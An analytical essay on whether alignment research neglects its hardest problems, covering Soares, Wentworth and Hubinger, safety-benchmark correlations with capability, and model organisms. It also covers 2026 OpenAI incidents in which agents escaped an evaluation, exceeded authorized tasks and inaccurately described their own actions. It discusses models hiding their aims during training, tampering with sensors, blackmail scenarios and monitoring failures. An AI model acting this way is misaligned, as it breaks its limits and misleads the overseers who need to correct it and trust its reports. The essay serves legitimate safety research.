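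Agents could make a registry much cheaper to run. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each agent described its method in a short paper before training began, and the software prevented later changes. The result went to a shared forum where the other agents could read it. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each condition had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is some evidence that sharing failures as well as successes helps.

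The main danger of a registry of negative results is that it could fill with poor ones. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues tried a few signals inside a model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Many such claims in a registry could drive researchers away from good ideas. Its organisers would need to require working code and a record of what the team tried, and to distinguish "this version failed" from "this idea can't work". The teams that maintain shared evaluation suites are well placed to run the registry, because their users already work on the same tasks.

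## Many papers, few on the hardest part of alignment

Some researchers think hardly anyone works on the most important question in alignment, and that this is a worse problem than crowding. A topic, meaning a group of papers with similar methods, can be crowded while the question that justified it stays neglected, because the papers all study something easier.

This claim assumes that most papers study a proxy (an easier problem that stands in for the real one), that progress on the proxy doesn't carry over to the real problem, and that few people work on the real problem directly. Arguing that researchers should switch to the real problem also requires assuming that they could make progress on it, since neglect alone doesn't make a problem tractable.

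### Three accounts of the hard part

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, put the claim most bluntly. In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (Soares, 2022), he reviews about a dozen research plans and concludes that most don't address what he considers the central difficulty. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many areas outside its training but its good behaviour doesn't. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children but also made them clever enough to invent birth control.

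Soares would consider it an enormous advance to build a highly capable AI that reliably made as much diamond as possible, even after such a jump. Diamond is much easier to define than truth or human welfare, so the task isolates the question of how to aim an AI at any chosen goal. In a companion post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he calls aiming an AI harder than deciding where to aim it. In his view, training a model to be truthful doesn't help unless there is some reason truthfulness would survive the jump when other trained behaviour wouldn't.

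He warns that most of the researchers in his dialogues are imaginary versions of real people, whom he has probably misunderstood in places. His estimate of how few people work on the hard part is also an impression rather than a count. He says he would be more hopeful if two hundred people were working on a hundred largely unrelated plans, even if he expected each plan to fail. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked, which would help much more than another hundred papers on a single plan.

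In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, focuses on how the field got this way. He compares it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where the light is. His main example of a hard problem comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows. If the AI can tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, a disaster may look exactly like success, and researchers have no failures to learn from. He argues that the real problem is what to do without accurate feedback, and that most newcomers who glimpse it go back to something easier.

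Career incentives affect which topics people choose, but Wentworth also describes a selection effect on who stays. For example, Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge for a few months, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on an easier topic, gets results, and keeps his funding. If equal numbers of newcomers start on hard and easy problems each year, and 80% of the people on hard problems give up each year compared with 20% on easy ones, the field will end up with four times as many people on easy problems, even though newcomers didn't favor them.

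Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, calls most current models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), but says developers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still read a model's output and tell if something is wrong. They will lose that ability once systems do things too complicated to check, or learn to hide their aims well.

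Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such tasks reward gathering resources and influence. With enough of this training, a model could become an agent with long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well in training so that nobody changed those goals. Training that rewards only results couldn't correct the model, because its results would look fine. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. He put the chance that the initial training on text would by itself produce a misaligned model at 5–10%, and has since lowered that to 1–5%.

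| | What makes alignment hard | Work that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | keeping an AI aimed at a goal when its abilities suddenly generalise | theory of how minds and concepts work, or far more ambitious interpretability |
| Wentworth | making progress when feedback can't be trusted | research by people with the technical skill of a physics postdoc |
| Hubinger | supervising systems smarter than people, and training on long tasks | interpretability, model organisms, scalable oversight and control, among others |

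These accounts overlap, but they lead to different research. Hubinger wants to use interpretability to keep feedback working, while Wentworth wants people who can make progress without feedback. Hubinger also thinks researchers can start studying the long-task problem now by creating small versions of it. Soares expects little further evidence before the jump, so his account is difficult to test, since good behaviour in today's models doesn't count against it.

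Whether the hard part is neglected therefore depends on whose account we use. On Hubinger's account, interpretability is directly relevant, and it is the largest safety subdomain at the main machine learning conferences. Soares also exempts interpretability from his complaint about effort, although he thinks its researchers aim too low. The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports him, because much of that work went into reconstruction scores. Model organisms and control, also on Hubinger's list, are rare at those conferences. The claim that almost nobody works on the hard part is plausible for Soares's problem and for some of Hubinger's, but not for everything that might help.

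The weakest premise is that newcomers could make progress. Alice couldn't find a way to start on her problem, which is a good reason for people like her to avoid it, even if few others work on it. Wentworth accepts this and proposes recruiting different people instead of redirecting the current ones. Soares thinks the theoretical work he likes would take a century at its recent pace, but wonders whether fifty people might do much better than the three to six he counts. That would mean increasing returns, but nobody has tried putting that many people on the work.

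### Safety scores that rise with capability

A proxy can fail by measuring something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a developer can train a bigger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

They combined the results of twelve general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score per model. The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of test results that varies most between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher meant safer. The figures below are for chat models available in 2024:

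| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | conversation quality, as a proxy for human preferences | 0.79 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions, used in oversight research | 0.78 |
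| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | resistance to attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | ethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability score explains 70.8% of the variation in the general benchmarks, so a typical one has a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with the score. TruthfulQA's correlation was 0.81, almost as high as that of an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks have this problem.

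The choice of formula alone can make a calibration metric track accuracy. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and the other is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475 (lower is better), so the more accurate model's score is about five times better. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

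A high correlation lowers the marginal return on further work. If larger models will soon avoid common misconceptions anyway, a paper that shows how to avoid them today saves only a little time. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

By that standard, some of the most crowded topics do well. In these data, jailbreak resistance and sycophancy both got worse with capability, and so did image classifiers' resistance to small deliberate changes, with a correlation of −0.42. So if another jailbreak paper adds little, it isn't because larger models will solve the problem by themselves. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. WMDP correlates negatively with capability almost by definition, because a model that knows more about everything usually knows more about weapons too.

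Their results also support Soares and Wentworth less than they might seem to. Ren and colleagues agree that many safety papers study poor proxies, but they blame alignment theory, which they call "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning safety research. They object to long verbal arguments about how deep learning will behave, though they accept that speculation can reveal possible failures. Correlations between chat models from 2024 can't settle this disagreement, because none of those models had the abilities that worry Soares.

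Later studies mostly agree that greater capability doesn't automatically bring good behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its tendency to act safely. *aiXamine* (2026) found that models with the same base but different safety training often differed more than models from different developers. It also found that a model may need a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour. Even within one family of models, a larger version can improve on one behaviour and get worse on another. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an experiment in which a larger version of a model that handles images relied much less on shortcuts from language (4.7% of cases instead of 27.5%) but was sycophantic about images more often (95.3% instead of 72.4%).

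The closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), examined safety benchmarks for agents. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation is based on 21 models, and such results can be fragile. In the team's own work, an apparent trade-off between two other benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with a sample of 18.

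They also found that whether a test measures capability can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. The correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the score covered both kinds of record and 0.16 when it covered only the safe ones. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score.

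None of this shows whether progress on one safety problem carries over to another. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, offer some evidence that it might. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, acceptance of correction and scheming. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, as we would expect if safety training carried over. But a developer that takes safety seriously probably works on all of these behaviours at once, which would produce the same pattern. Self-preservation was the main exception, and it is one of the tendencies Hubinger expects long tasks to reward. A better test would be to train a model on one behaviour and check whether the others improve.

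### The case for working on easier problems

The most common defence of proxies is that easy cases help researchers develop methods. Hubinger makes this argument for model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw. Because researchers planted the flaw, they can tell whether a remedy works, which they couldn't do with a model that successfully hid its aims. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares model organisms to the fruit flies that biologists study. According to Hubinger, work on them has already shown the value of inoculation prompting, a way of wording training prompts so that bad behaviour learned in one setting is less likely to spread to others.

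Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman defended much simpler experiments in an exchange that Soares included in his post. They had published an image benchmark in which every training photo shows a face with a matching word written on it, such as "happy" on a smiling face. The benchmark then tests the classifier on faces with the wrong word. The classifier should detect that either the face or the word could explain its training labels, and prompt a person to say which one matters. Armstrong argued that after many years of work, philosophy and mathematics had taken this question as far as they could, at least for now, and that practical experiments had already improved the theory. Gorman added that alignment has to be scaled down to something people can start on today, since nobody knows when or where a far more capable AI will appear.

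Soares agreed that asking for clarification is useful and that it would be embarrassing not to try it, but he didn't see how it would help anyone aim a much more capable system in the first place. Armstrong and Gorman had a plausible route from small experiments to general insight, but it is easy to claim that work on any toy problem will generalise. Researchers studying image classifiers had the same hope, and their best defence for handwritten digits failed as soon as testers changed the rules. Model organisms could fail in the same way if planted flaws turn out to be easier to remove than natural ones. Researchers can check this with flaws that developers have found in their own models, and a paper that did so would be more useful than another paper on a planted flaw.

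People who think alignment is neglected can still favour experiments over theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that too few people work seriously on alignment, but is sceptical of attempts to solve it with mathematical proofs, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments. On this view, the field needs more ambitious experiments.

Other researchers question whether the hard part is separate from the problems people already study. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI (2025) described deception, reward hacking (gaming the score that a model is trained on) and sycophancy as serious enough to make developers withdraw models. If AI keeps improving gradually, as Gleave could reasonably assume, these problems may be early forms of the dangerous failures rather than distractions from them. A critical review beneath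 Wentworth's essay argues that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible choice to prioritise tractable problems. It also cites Leo Gao, who pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway.

These are fair objections to Wentworth's certainty, and he said at the outset that he would take the claim of streetlighting as given. They defend crowded topics less well. If nobody knows which problem is the hard one, that is a reason to spread researchers over many problems rather than have them produce a hundred variations on one attack.

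Publication counts could also make the hard part look more neglected than it is. The essays by Soares, Wentworth and Hubinger are all forum posts, and Hubinger's began as an internal Anthropic document, so a count of conference papers would miss them. It would also miss ILIAD, the theory conference where Wentworth met many of the people he considers capable of working on hard problems. Soares was talking about hours of work, which nobody has measured. A survey of how researchers divide their time would be a better test than any list of papers. But work that stays inside a company leaves a gap, because outsiders can't check it or build on it.

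### Two failures at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

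GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A developer that measured only task completion would have seen an improvement.

If neglect of the hard part is already causing trouble, it should show up in failures like these. Jailbreak papers are of little help in studying them, since the reports don't describe anyone tricking the models into misbehaving. Most agent-safety benchmarks aren't much more relevant. Of the four that Wang and colleagues audited, two test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, one tests whether it carries out harmful requests, and R-Judge tests how well it judges other agents' actions. None of them mainly tests whether an agent with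 a legitimate task exceeds its authority in order to finish it.

The blackmail and leaking scenarios are more relevant because the model chooses to misbehave in them. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, is also more relevant. In this simulation, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. Research on honesty is also relevant to the inaccurate reports, especially if it tests what a model says about its own actions and not just about facts.

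Monitoring and control research deals with what happens when training has failed to prevent such behaviour. In a separate incident on 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet when it should have been offline. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run, as Mint reports. A better detector would have saved at most 15 minutes, so work on how developers should respond to alarms and how to stop agents automatically would have helped more. Ordinary computer security matters here too, but counts of safety papers don't include most of it.

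Monitoring, control and scheming make up only about 4% of the safety papers at the three main conferences, so the failures fall in areas with few papers. But two publicised cases are a small sample, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic model in 2025 involved a much more popular topic. Companies also do a lot of unpublished work on monitoring. The incidents are a reasonable argument for more public research on agents that exceed their authority, but weaker evidence that the field ignores its central problem.

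They also aren't clear examples of what anyone considers the hard part of alignment. By Hubinger's standard, GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour was an easy case, because OpenAI found it in testing before release. It resembles Wentworth's problem in that false reports corrupt feedback, but the testers could evidently compare the reports with what the model had done. Soares might see abilities improving while obedience got worse, but he predicts a sudden change, and this one was gradual and visible.

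OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression, and its findings would be more informative than the incident. If the cause was training that rewarded agents for finishing long tasks, that would be some of the first evidence for Hubinger's main worry from a model intended for release. If OpenAI could fix the problem by adding examples of agents asking for permission, and the fix held up on unfamiliar tasks, that would be good evidence for the view that easy methods carry over.
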